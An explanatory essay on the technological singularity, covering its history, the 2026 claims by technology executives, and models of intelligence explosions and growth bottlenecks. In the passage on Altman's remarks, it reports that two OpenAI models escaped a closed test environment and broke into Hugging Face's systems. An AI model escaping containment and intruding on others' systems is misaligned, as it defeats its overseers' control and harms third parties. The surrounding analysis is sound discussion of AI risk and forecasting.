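# Would the singularity change everything, and would that be a reason for optimism?

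## What does it mean to say the singularity will change everything?

The technological singularity is a supposed threshold beyond which technological change is so fast or so deep that present expectations no longer apply. Most people who use the term now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, by thinking better than humans and so speeding up whatever depends on thought. Some expect this within a few years. In 2026, several heads of technology companies announced that it had already begun.

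People who expect a singularity often say it will "change everything". That phrase can stand for several different predictions, partly because the word "singularity" has picked up several meanings since the 1950s.

### Where the idea comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in a conversation with Stanislaw Ulam, who recorded it in 1958. In Ulam's paraphrase, technical progress was accelerating towards some singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not report how or when this would happen.

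The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

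*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) quoted both men and gave the idea its best-known form. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, expected technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence within thirty years. He saw four ways this could happen: a computer might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, people might become so closely coupled to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge argued that once a greater intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up and produces an even greater intelligence in less time. He compared this step to the one that separates humans from other animals. Other animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, but people can try things out in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands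 of times faster.

For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", though he remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a book chapter on the word's rival meanings, quotes his definition of the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, from business models to "death itself". Jeremy Kahn, in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), notes that Kurzweil added to Vinge's idea the prediction that people would leave the limits of their biology behind and merge with computers. Kurzweil expected AI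 to reach human level around 2029 and the merger to happen around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that the definitions of the singularity then in use conflict with one another. Three of them cause most of the confusion.

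Kurzweil uses "singularity" mainly to mean ever faster change. Technology improves at a rising rate, and a forecaster can extrapolate the curve without waiting for any special event. "Everything" then means everything that technology affects, all of which changes faster. Transpolitica points out that Singularity University, which offers courses on fast-improving technologies, uses the word in a much weaker sense, for little more than what happened to film when digital cameras overtook it. In that sense, a singularity changes one industry at a time, and "everything" is an exaggeration.

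Vinge often uses "singularity" to mean a point past which prediction fails. In a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni* he likened the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and said it already made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write. Ten years later he described science-fiction writers running into an opaque wall across the future. In this sense, "everything" means everything a person might want to forecast. This claim is about what people can know, and it leaves open how much the future will differ from the present. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had written in 1873 of "singular points", such as a watershed where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys a traveller goes down into. Nobody can say beforehand which valley it will be, though both may be ordinary.

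Good's intelligence explosion would end humans' position as the most intelligent beings on the planet, so "everything" means whatever depends on that position. Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, sharpen their wits by talking to each other and at some stage take control. Transpolitica compares people after such a change to gorillas and dolphins now, whose fate depends on what a more intelligent species decides.

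The three meanings do not fit together well. Kurzweil extends his curve to 2045 and describes what lies there, but if the singularity is a horizon, nobody can make that prediction. A smooth curve also has no explosion in it. And an intelligence explosion might have a fairly predictable outcome if Good's machine turned out to be docile and did what its owners asked.

### Size, date, form and direction

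Any prediction of a great change has four parts, which the example of the car illustrates. Suppose an engineer in 1895 predicts that the car will remake the city.

*Size* is how much the change alters the world, regardless of when it comes or what shape it takes. The car, for example, might remain a luxury for the rich, or it might determine where most people live, work and shop.

*Date* means when the change comes and how long it takes. The date could be when a few cars are on the road in the engineer's own town, or several decades later, when there is a car outside most houses.

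*Form* is the technology, products and institutions through which the change happens. The engineer would have to guess whether cars would run on petrol, steam or electricity, and whether people would own or hire them. He would also have to foresee driving licences, filling stations and suburbs.

*Direction* is whether the change makes things better or worse, and for whom. When cars replace horses, a farming family can reach a hospital in time, a harness-maker loses his trade, and a driver kills a child on a street where children used to play.

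Our engineer could be right about the remade city and still lose all his money on steam.

Predictions of a singularity usually combine several of these parts in one sentence. Transpolitica defines the singularity as a radical discontinuity in human history, set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasting a decade at most, with outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. The discontinuity describes the size of the change, and the AIs describe its form. The definition only partly specifies the date, since it gives a duration without a starting point, and it leaves the direction open.

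Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, likes to compare the coming change to the Industrial Revolution. In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) introduces and Stanford's business school published as a transcript, he told the audience to expect ten times the impact, ten times faster, within a decade instead of a century. He multiplied the two into "a hundred X", but that figure measures the rate of change. If the whole change is ten times as large and takes a tenth of the time, each year brings a hundred times as much of it, but the total is still only ten times as large, which is a good deal less than everything. No one has a unit for measuring the impact of the Industrial Revolution, so even the ten is figurative. Hassabis offered it as something an audience could grasp, and thought it was probably too low.

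### What "everything" could cover

Very large changes are usually compared to industrialisation, which altered the lives of nearly everyone it reached but also left a lot unchanged. The table lists four things that "everything" might cover, what industrialisation did to each, and what more a total change would have to do.

| What might change | What industrialisation did | What a total change would have to do |
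|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Made growth visible within one lifetime, where earlier generations had barely noticed it | Pack a lifetime's growth into a year or two |
| Who makes decisions | Moved power from landowners towards manufacturers, officials and voters, all of them human | Move decisions from people to machines |
| Human bodies and minds | Fed and housed people better, and left ageing and intelligence much as nature made them | Alter how people think, age and die |
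| What people value | Weakened the village and the church, while people went on wanting children, comfort and respect | Alter the wants themselves, or hand the future to beings with other wants |

Growth is the only row that a bigger version of industrialisation would satisfy. The other three require a different kind of change, so forecasting very fast growth does not amount to forecasting any of them. Kurzweil's range, from business models to death, includes both kinds, since industrialists repeatedly overturned business models but did not change the fact that people die. Vinge's comparison with the rise of human beings among the animals clearly describes the second kind.

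In the Stanford conversation, Hassabis proposed scarcity as another candidate. He argued that every economic system so far grew up in a world where one person's gain tended to be another's loss. He thinks AI could end that condition and force people to invent a new kind of economy. This too would be a real break, because industrialisation made many goods cheap without ending the need to share out scarce ones. But it depends on further events, including the use of resources from across the solar system, which he expects within ten to thirty years if the technology goes right.

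### The announcements of 2026

For most of the word's history, people used "singularity" to mean a future event. In 2026, a number of technology executives described it as already under way. Their statements are threshold claims, meaning claims that society is near, at or past the singularity. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competing AI company, announced in January that "we have entered the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January. They conceded in the same letter that the term was fuzzy and perhaps overworked, as Kahn reports.

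The statement that drew the most attention came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) places the remark a few days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a test, had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC News defined the singularity as the point at which the technology can improve itself, which is close to Good's meaning. Altman's version is milder. In a 2025 blog post called "The Gentle Singularity", he described a gradual transformation in which each new capability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that people can then take every new capability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. It is hard to think of an observation that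 would count against such a claim.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the fullest argument in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defines the singularity as AI systems drastically speeding up scientific and technical progress as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up. He told his audience that "the singularity is here", though in his introduction to the printed text he prefers "the early stages". As evidence, he says that AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of engineers, and that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He adds that AI has contributed core ideas to the solution of old mathematical problems, and that biologists have used it to design viruses from scratch. Clark calls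 the scientific cases "first signs" that AI may be capable of work at the frontier.

Hassabis claimed less. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity", and told Semafor, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he took "singularity" to mean the era we are in. At Stanford the same week, he tied it to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, which he expects in about 2030. On that account, the foothills would be the years before AGI. He also complained that some of his peers speak with far too much certainty, and suggested that the public may suspect motives such as raising money. It is fair to keep that suspicion in mind with all of these statements, since every speaker leads a company that gains if investors believe him.

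Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, openly disagreed. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disputes the singularity's size and the idea that it will end badly, but his remarks here don't address whether it has begun. In TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, he denies that any researcher has a reasonable ability to build "god AI", a system that fully understands language, molecules, proteins and physics. Yet in March 2026 he said "I think we've achieved AGI", according to Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. He was answering an interviewer who had defined AGI as a system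 able to build a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and he soon added that the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia were zero. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that in September he called forecasts of human extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific.

The announcements fall short of Vinge's own definition of the singularity. Clark quotes Vinge in his lecture, including the sentence about progress speeding up when greater-than-human intelligence drives it. But Vinge defined the singularity by the greater intelligence and treated the speed as a consequence. Doing better than most engineers falls well short of that, and even further short of Good's machine, which had to beat every person at everything. Stripe's evidence is further still from Vinge's definition. Kahn reports the company's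 figures for 2026, which show that new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year and that incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled. These are startling numbers for a payments firm, but a surge in new businesses sounds more like the glut of riches that Vinge distinguished from the singularity.

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for the announcements. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 outstanding problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. If the proofs hold up, a machine has surpassed human experts across a good part of one field, and people are struggling to keep up with it. Vinge might have been impressed, and he also allowed that a person working closely with a computer could count as superhuman. But in 1993 he thought that a PhD with a good workstation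 could already get top marks in any written intelligence test, and he did not conclude that the singularity had arrived.

Vinge's other criterion for the singularity was that people would have to discard their old models of the world. Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" but used it to advise economists and bankers on how countries can share in the benefits, which assumes that they can still see far enough ahead to plan. Vinge expected talk of the singularity to become common as it drew near, but he thought the event itself would still come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off. By his definition, the statements of 2026 describe the approach to the singularity. Clark and Hassabis may still be right in their own terms, because faster science and a new era are both easier to reach than what Vinge meant.

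Discussions of the singularity involve three claims: that a great change is coming, that it will be total, and that it will be good. Altman combined the first and third when he called the singularity "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Others accept one claim but reject another. Vinge expected a great change that would end the human era, but he thought the result could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction among the possibilities. Huang expects AI to do a great deal of good but dismisses the idea of a god-like machine that would make the change total.

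## Could technological progress speed up without limit?

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in the journal *Science*, used two thousand years of population estimates to calculate that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The day passed quietly, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026).

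The forecast was partly a joke. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, picked 13 November because it was his birthday, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). Time (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population, and wanted to get people's attention so that they would control their numbers. But the mathematics was sound, and the actual population kept up with the curve for another three decades. People who expect an intelligence explosion often rely on the same kind of mathematics, with machines in place of people, so how the formula works and why it failed are relevant to their argument.

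### How a population can reach infinity on paper

Let *N* be the number of people and *a* the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. The population then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *aN*

If *a* stays constant, the population grows exponentially. It doubles in equal periods but is finite on every date. For most species, biologists assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because animals in a crowded place compete for food. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until their number levels off.

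Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for human beings. People can talk to each other, so they can cooperate, and a large population that cooperates can protect itself from nature better than a small one. On this assumption, more people means a higher growth rate. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so that *a* = *cN* for some constant *c*, and

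d*N*/d*t* = *cN*²

When *N* grows in this way, 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *c*, every year. On a graph, 1/*N* is a straight line that slopes downwards and reaches zero on a definite date. The formula makes *N* infinite on that date. This is called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself.

The published formula allows for a slightly different relationship between numbers and growth:

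*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

Here *t*₀ is doomsday, and *t*₀ − *t* is the number of years left. The researchers fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The fit gave a *K* of 1.79 × 10¹¹, a *k* of 0.990 and a doomsday date of 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. Since *k* is close to 1, the simple version above is very nearly right. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent.

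With these constants, the formula gives a population of 2.79 billion at the start of 1960. There were 66.87 years left then. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion. The table compares this and three later values with the real population.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.79 | about 3.0 |
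| Start of 1999 | 6.64 | about 6.0 |
| Middle of 2023 | 53.8 | 8.06 |
| Start of 2025 | 96.3 | about 8.2 |

The formula's estimate was still only about a tenth too high in 1999, but by 2025 it was nearly twelve times the real population. The growth rate it implies rises from an ordinary 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 53 per cent at the start of 2025. Because about half of all people are female, growth that fast would require every woman and girl on Earth, of any age, to give birth more than once a year.

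On the researchers' curve, the population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and had to double infinitely often in the remaining 67 years. They reassured readers that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, which is true if you count years but not if you count doublings. In hyperbolic forecasts generally, the dates look close, but nearly all of the predicted growth lies beyond anything observed.

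### Why the curve fitted, and why it broke

One explanation for the fit is that more people have more ideas, some of which improve farming, and better farming feeds more people. For most of history, this loop raised population much more than living standards, since families who could feed more children generally had them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts how the economist Michael Kremer studied the last million years in terms of this loop in 1993. He found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which is the assumption behind von Foerster's equation.

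Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, fitted the equation again using population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. The plot is straight only from about 1700 to 2000. Between 10,000 and 3000 BC, he finds slow exponential growth, with the population taking nearly three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up gradually, and the number of people added each year jumped about fourfold around 1700. If extended, the straight line after that jump would imply an infinite population in 2030, only a few years after von Foerster's date.

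Yakovenko attributes the jump to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing as evidence that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But we can't tell from this whether coal or ideas mattered more, because people needed new ideas, such as the steam engine, to make full use of coal. His result still weakens the claim that one unbroken loop explains all of history. If he is right, the famous fit over two thousand years was good for only three hundred of them, and the earlier estimates were too few and too rough to show the difference.

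The loop broke when more food stopped leading to more children. The population growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that medicine, hygiene and better food had driven population growth by keeping more children alive. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer of them, especially in cities and where contraception was available.

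The break in the trend took thirty years to show in the population totals. During the 1960s the population grew by about 2 per cent a year, faster than the formula required, so it ran ahead of the curve. It was still ahead in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the formula required 2 per cent growth by 1977 and more every year after that, while real growth was slowing down. The population fell behind the curve in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026).

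As a remedy, von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. It fell without a world authority having to build a peoplo-stat, mostly because couples decided how many children they wanted.

Forecasts of future population are less certain. Yakovenko expects the population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, as Origo reports. The UN's forecast looks safer because Yakovenko's date follows from his choice of formula, which bends the hyperbola into a symmetrical hump centred on the year in which it would have reached infinity. The population is also growing by roughly 70 million a year, which would have taken it past his maximum by about the end of 2025.

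### Putting machines in the loop

The world economy's growth rate, much like the population's, rose for centuries and then stopped rising in the second half of the twentieth century. One explanation, based on the loop between people and ideas, is that societies were getting richer but had stopped turning their wealth into ever larger numbers of potential inventors, while machines such as tractors and power stations replaced only physical labour.

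AI could restore this feedback loop. If a company can buy computer chips and run AI researchers on them, it can turn money directly into research. That research might produce better AI, which would earn more money to buy more chips. Raising and educating a scientist takes about twenty-five years, while copying a program takes minutes. The new loop also wouldn't depend on how many children people want, as the old loop did until people began wanting fewer.

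The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985 how fast such a loop might go. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years thanks to the work of human engineers, and that AI then takes over the engineers' work. After the first doubling, the AI runs twice as fast, so it needs only one year to do the next two years' work. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time is

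2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings you add. By the end of the fourth year, the computers have doubled in speed infinitely many times. Von Foerster's population followed the same pattern, doubling each time about half of the remaining years had passed.

The later steps in Solomonoff's example seem much less plausible than the early ones. The tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, and by then the computers are a thousand times faster than at the start. The twentieth takes two minutes, in which the AI would have to design a better chip, build or convert a factory, make the chips, install them and move itself onto them. Much faster thinking would help with the design, but it would not make furnaces heat up or lorries travel a million times faster.

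### The conditions for a true singularity

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows why the length of each step matters so much. Most models of an intelligence explosion treat progress as continuous. They describe capability, *A*, with an equation such as

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*r*

When *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is greater than 1, it is hyperbolic, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. In this equation, any growth that stays faster than exponential leads to a singularity.

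Real improvement happens in separate cycles, however. An AI helps to design a better AI, somebody trains and installs the new one, and only then can it help to design the next. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. He proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps.
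- The gains from all the cycles must add up to more than any finite amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Solomonoff's example meets both. Suppose instead that the cycles last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. They still shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. The first 31 cycles take just over four years, and it takes more than 12,000 to fill ten years. Only finitely many cycles fit into any period, so capability stays finite on every date, even if each cycle improves the AI by far more than the last. If the cycles do shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite, adding the same small improvement each time is sufficient for a singularity.

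A true singularity is impossible if generation times have any minimum, whether a week or a second. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly while the model itself stays the same.

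Growth could be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. For example, an AI's capability might grow by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that, with the rate continuing to rise by ten points a month. Its capability would still be finite on every date, although many people who saw those first three months would assume that it was heading for infinity.

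Ord describes a path he considers plausible. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI does more of the work, each cycle of progress gets shorter and the growth rate rises. When the cycles cannot get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but much faster. Finally it levels off at some ceiling, such as the limits of silicon chips, of the available training data or of intelligence itself. He notes that the ceiling could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point, so a model with an impossible endpoint might still describe most of the path quite well.

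So progress almost certainly cannot literally speed up without limit, but it could still speed up enough to cause concern. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, and society would then have to cope with a decade's progress every year. This would not require a singularity, and it is the speed Hassabis told his Stanford audience to expect.

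### Does research pay for more research?

Ord's conditions determine whether growth could ever reach infinity. Whether it would speed up at all depends on how much each round of research contributes to the next. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, tries to measure this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He asks whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed.

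Many models add up researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that this implies enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

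He shows that a lasting acceleration requires AI both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, research is held up by the tasks that only humans can do. If it only takes on new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, so there is no gain in research capacity.

Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each kind of progress. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. New ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. If the return is above 1, the improvement more than makes up for this and progress speeds up. If it is below 1, progress slows down. The capability return works the same way, but measures how quickly AI raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research. Both returns have to exceed 1 for progress to keep speeding up.

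His central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07. AI's efficiency has multiplied by about 2.5 each year and the research staff of the leading companies by about 2.4, so on a logarithmic scale efficiency has grown 7 per cent faster than staff. The plausible range for the return is 0.45 to 2.52. His estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli bases the capability figure on tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Since 2023, this length has doubled about every 131 days. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only humans could do before. But he takes the mix of long and short tasks from METR's test set, and research inside an AI company may contain more long and awkward tasks. If so, the true return would be lower.

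Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values from these ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too rough and come from the recent past. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck. Researchers also know least about efficiency, and published estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten.

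Growth can accelerate slowly even when the return is above 1. In Tadepalli's model, a return of 1.07 means that doubling the total stock of research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent. The stock would have to double some fourteen times before the growth rate doubled. Because his model is continuous, even this slow acceleration eventually leads to infinity, but a minimum generation time would prevent that. With a return of 2, the growth rate would double every time the stock of research doubled.

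The model also has gaps that could move the answer in either direction. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He treats an AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency, and he never allows research to become fully automatic.

### A series of jumps

The path Ord describes, from one steady growth rate to a much faster one, resembles a pattern that the economist Robin Hanson found in economic history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson argued that the world economy has gone through three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, rather than following a single accelerating curve. In his model, the hunters' economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farmers' about every 900 years, while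 the industrial economy, once fully established, doubles about every six years.

Each period was therefore more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continued, the next economy would double in about nine to sixteen days. The economy also grew a few hundredfold during each of the earlier periods. From this, Hanson concluded that another jump might well come within the next century, though he said the evidence only weakly suggested it.

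Hanson's model, unlike the hyperbola, can explain why economic growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. It predicts that growth is steady after a jump and never reaches infinity. The jump that Yakovenko finds around 1700 fits Hanson's account fairly well, although population growth then kept accelerating for more than two centuries. Hanson thought that industry had combined with farming instead of simply replacing it, which would make the transition slow.

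Hanson's three periods contain only two jumps, and a pattern drawn from two cases could easily be a coincidence. The economic figures for the hunters are also largely guesswork. The world economy has not reached the industrial growth rate in his model, since at 3 per cent a year it takes 23 years to double. Nor does the pattern show what would cause the next jump. AI is an obvious candidate, but any technology with the same effect on growth would fit the same curve.

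### The objections of Thorstad and Nordhaus

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that predicting such an extraordinary event requires extraordinary evidence, which supporters of the hypothesis have not provided. He then gives several reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow down.

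One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But the same figures can also support the case for an explosion. Over about four decades, chip density doubled roughly 20 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so each doubling of research produced nearly five doublings of density. By Tadepalli's test, that is a return of almost 5. If faster chips could have done the researchers' jobs, each doubling of research would have produced more than enough capacity for the next, even though ideas were getting harder to find. But the chips couldn't do those jobs, and chip factories also became enormously expensive.

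Thorstad also argues that more computing power brings disappointing gains in intelligence. In chess, for example, exponential increases in computing power have raised programs' ratings by only a steady amount each year. Ord's work on measurement contains a good reply. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Nobody can say which of these is the natural measure of intelligence, so the chess results can't show whether progress is slow or fast. The reply is limited, though, because switching to a logarithmic scale cannot create or remove a true singularity.

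His other objections are harder to answer. He expects bottlenecks, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Tadepalli includes one bottleneck in his model and finds that AI may well overcome it, but he leaves out another, experiments. Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as the energy that chips consume. These rule out infinite growth, but we can't tell from them whether growth would stop after a tenfold improvement or a millionfold one. As for the burden of proof, growth did accelerate for several centuries, so an accelerating loop has a precedent. The best example is the growth described by von Foerster's curve, but that acceleration ended, and another might too.

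In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus reasoned that rapid progress in computing would make the whole economy take off only if computers could readily replace other things. If they can't, computing becomes cheap and plentiful, but growth depends on whatever remains scarce. Nordhaus ran several tests on economic statistics for signs that should accompany a take-off, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, especially information technology. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

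These tests have the advantage of using real data on the whole economy. But the data predate the current generation of AI, when computers could do only a small part of what researchers do. An intelligence explosion could also begin inside a few companies and show up in national statistics much later, because most businesses adopt new technology slowly. Nordhaus's results are good reason to doubt claims that the economy has already taken off, but they are weaker evidence on whether AI research could take off.

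### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best place to look for the loop is therefore inside the AI companies. Anthropic, for example, divided its work on new models into 378 kinds of task and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), it reported that its AI, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier. People still supervise that work. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or their individual scores, so outsiders cannot check them.

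Anthropic has also reported that it finds no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as much human effort as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The same arithmetic applies to Clark's claim that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code, since writing code is only one part of research.

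METR's results do not by themselves show that the loop is already at work. The length of task that AI can complete doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but about every 131 days from 2023. Over the same period, however, AI companies were training their models with far more computing power and hiring many more researchers, and progress that speeds up because companies spend more is not evidence of a loop that could keep itself going. Tadepalli adopts an estimate that better software accounts for only 46 per cent of the growth in task length.

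Task length is also a poor guide to a singularity, as Ord explains. An AI that became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests would have an infinite measured task length, but it could still be bad at learning new things or having original ideas. METR also says its current tests cannot measure lengths beyond 16 hours.

Economists are starting to look for better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes capability from efficiency, but it concentrates on directly measuring how strongly each part of the loop responds to the others. Tadepalli says that his own approach requires more assumptions, though it makes better use of past data. Neither approach can give a final answer. Ord proves that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a true singularity, since the returns could always rise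 or fall later.

Companies could report how long their cycles take. Ord suggests that governments might require this, especially for the main training of new models and the further training that follows. If those times keep falling, AI research may be speeding itself up. If they level off at a few months, AI may continue to improve very quickly, but not in the way Solomonoff's example requires.

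## If technology raced ahead, would everything else change?

If AI research began to speed itself up, and machines soon designed chips and proved theorems far faster than people can, hospitals, farms and courts would not automatically change as fast. Somebody has to turn an invention into a product, and other people have to buy it, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. Clark's evidence that the singularity is here came from software, mathematics and biology laboratories. Even if he is right about all of it, he has described what AI can do, and the effect on everybody else needs a separate argument.

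### How one slow step limits a fast process

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop. For nine of those years, chemists search for a molecule, test it and write up their results, and AI could speed up all of that work. For the remaining year, doctors give the medicine to patients and wait to see whether it harms them, and AI can't shorten that wait, however intelligent it is.

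| Speed of the first nine years' work | Time it takes | Time for the whole medicine | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 4.5 years | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
| 10 times as fast | 11 months | 1.9 years | 5.3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 33 days | 1.09 years | 9.2 times |
| Instant | None | 1 year | 10 times |

If a tenth of a task cannot be sped up, the whole can go at most ten times faster. More generally, let *b* be the share of the time that cannot be shortened, and let the rest go *s* times faster. Then

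overall gain = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, the gain approaches 1/*b* and never passes it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used it to show why adding processors to a computer brings smaller and smaller gains.

The limit is less strict than it looks. A tenfold gain is already enormous, and it applies to one medicine at a time. A company with very cheap research could have a hundred medicines in trials at once, so patients would get a hundred times as many, each after a year's wait. It would then need a hundred times as many volunteers, and a shortage of them might become the new bottleneck. People have a strong reason to work on a step that holds up everything else, so researchers might also find an early sign of harm in the blood and cut the wait to a month.

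So the formula gives the limit for a fixed way of working. How much technology changes society depends on how quickly people can find new ways of working, and history offers some evidence on that.

### Steam took eighty years, electricity forty

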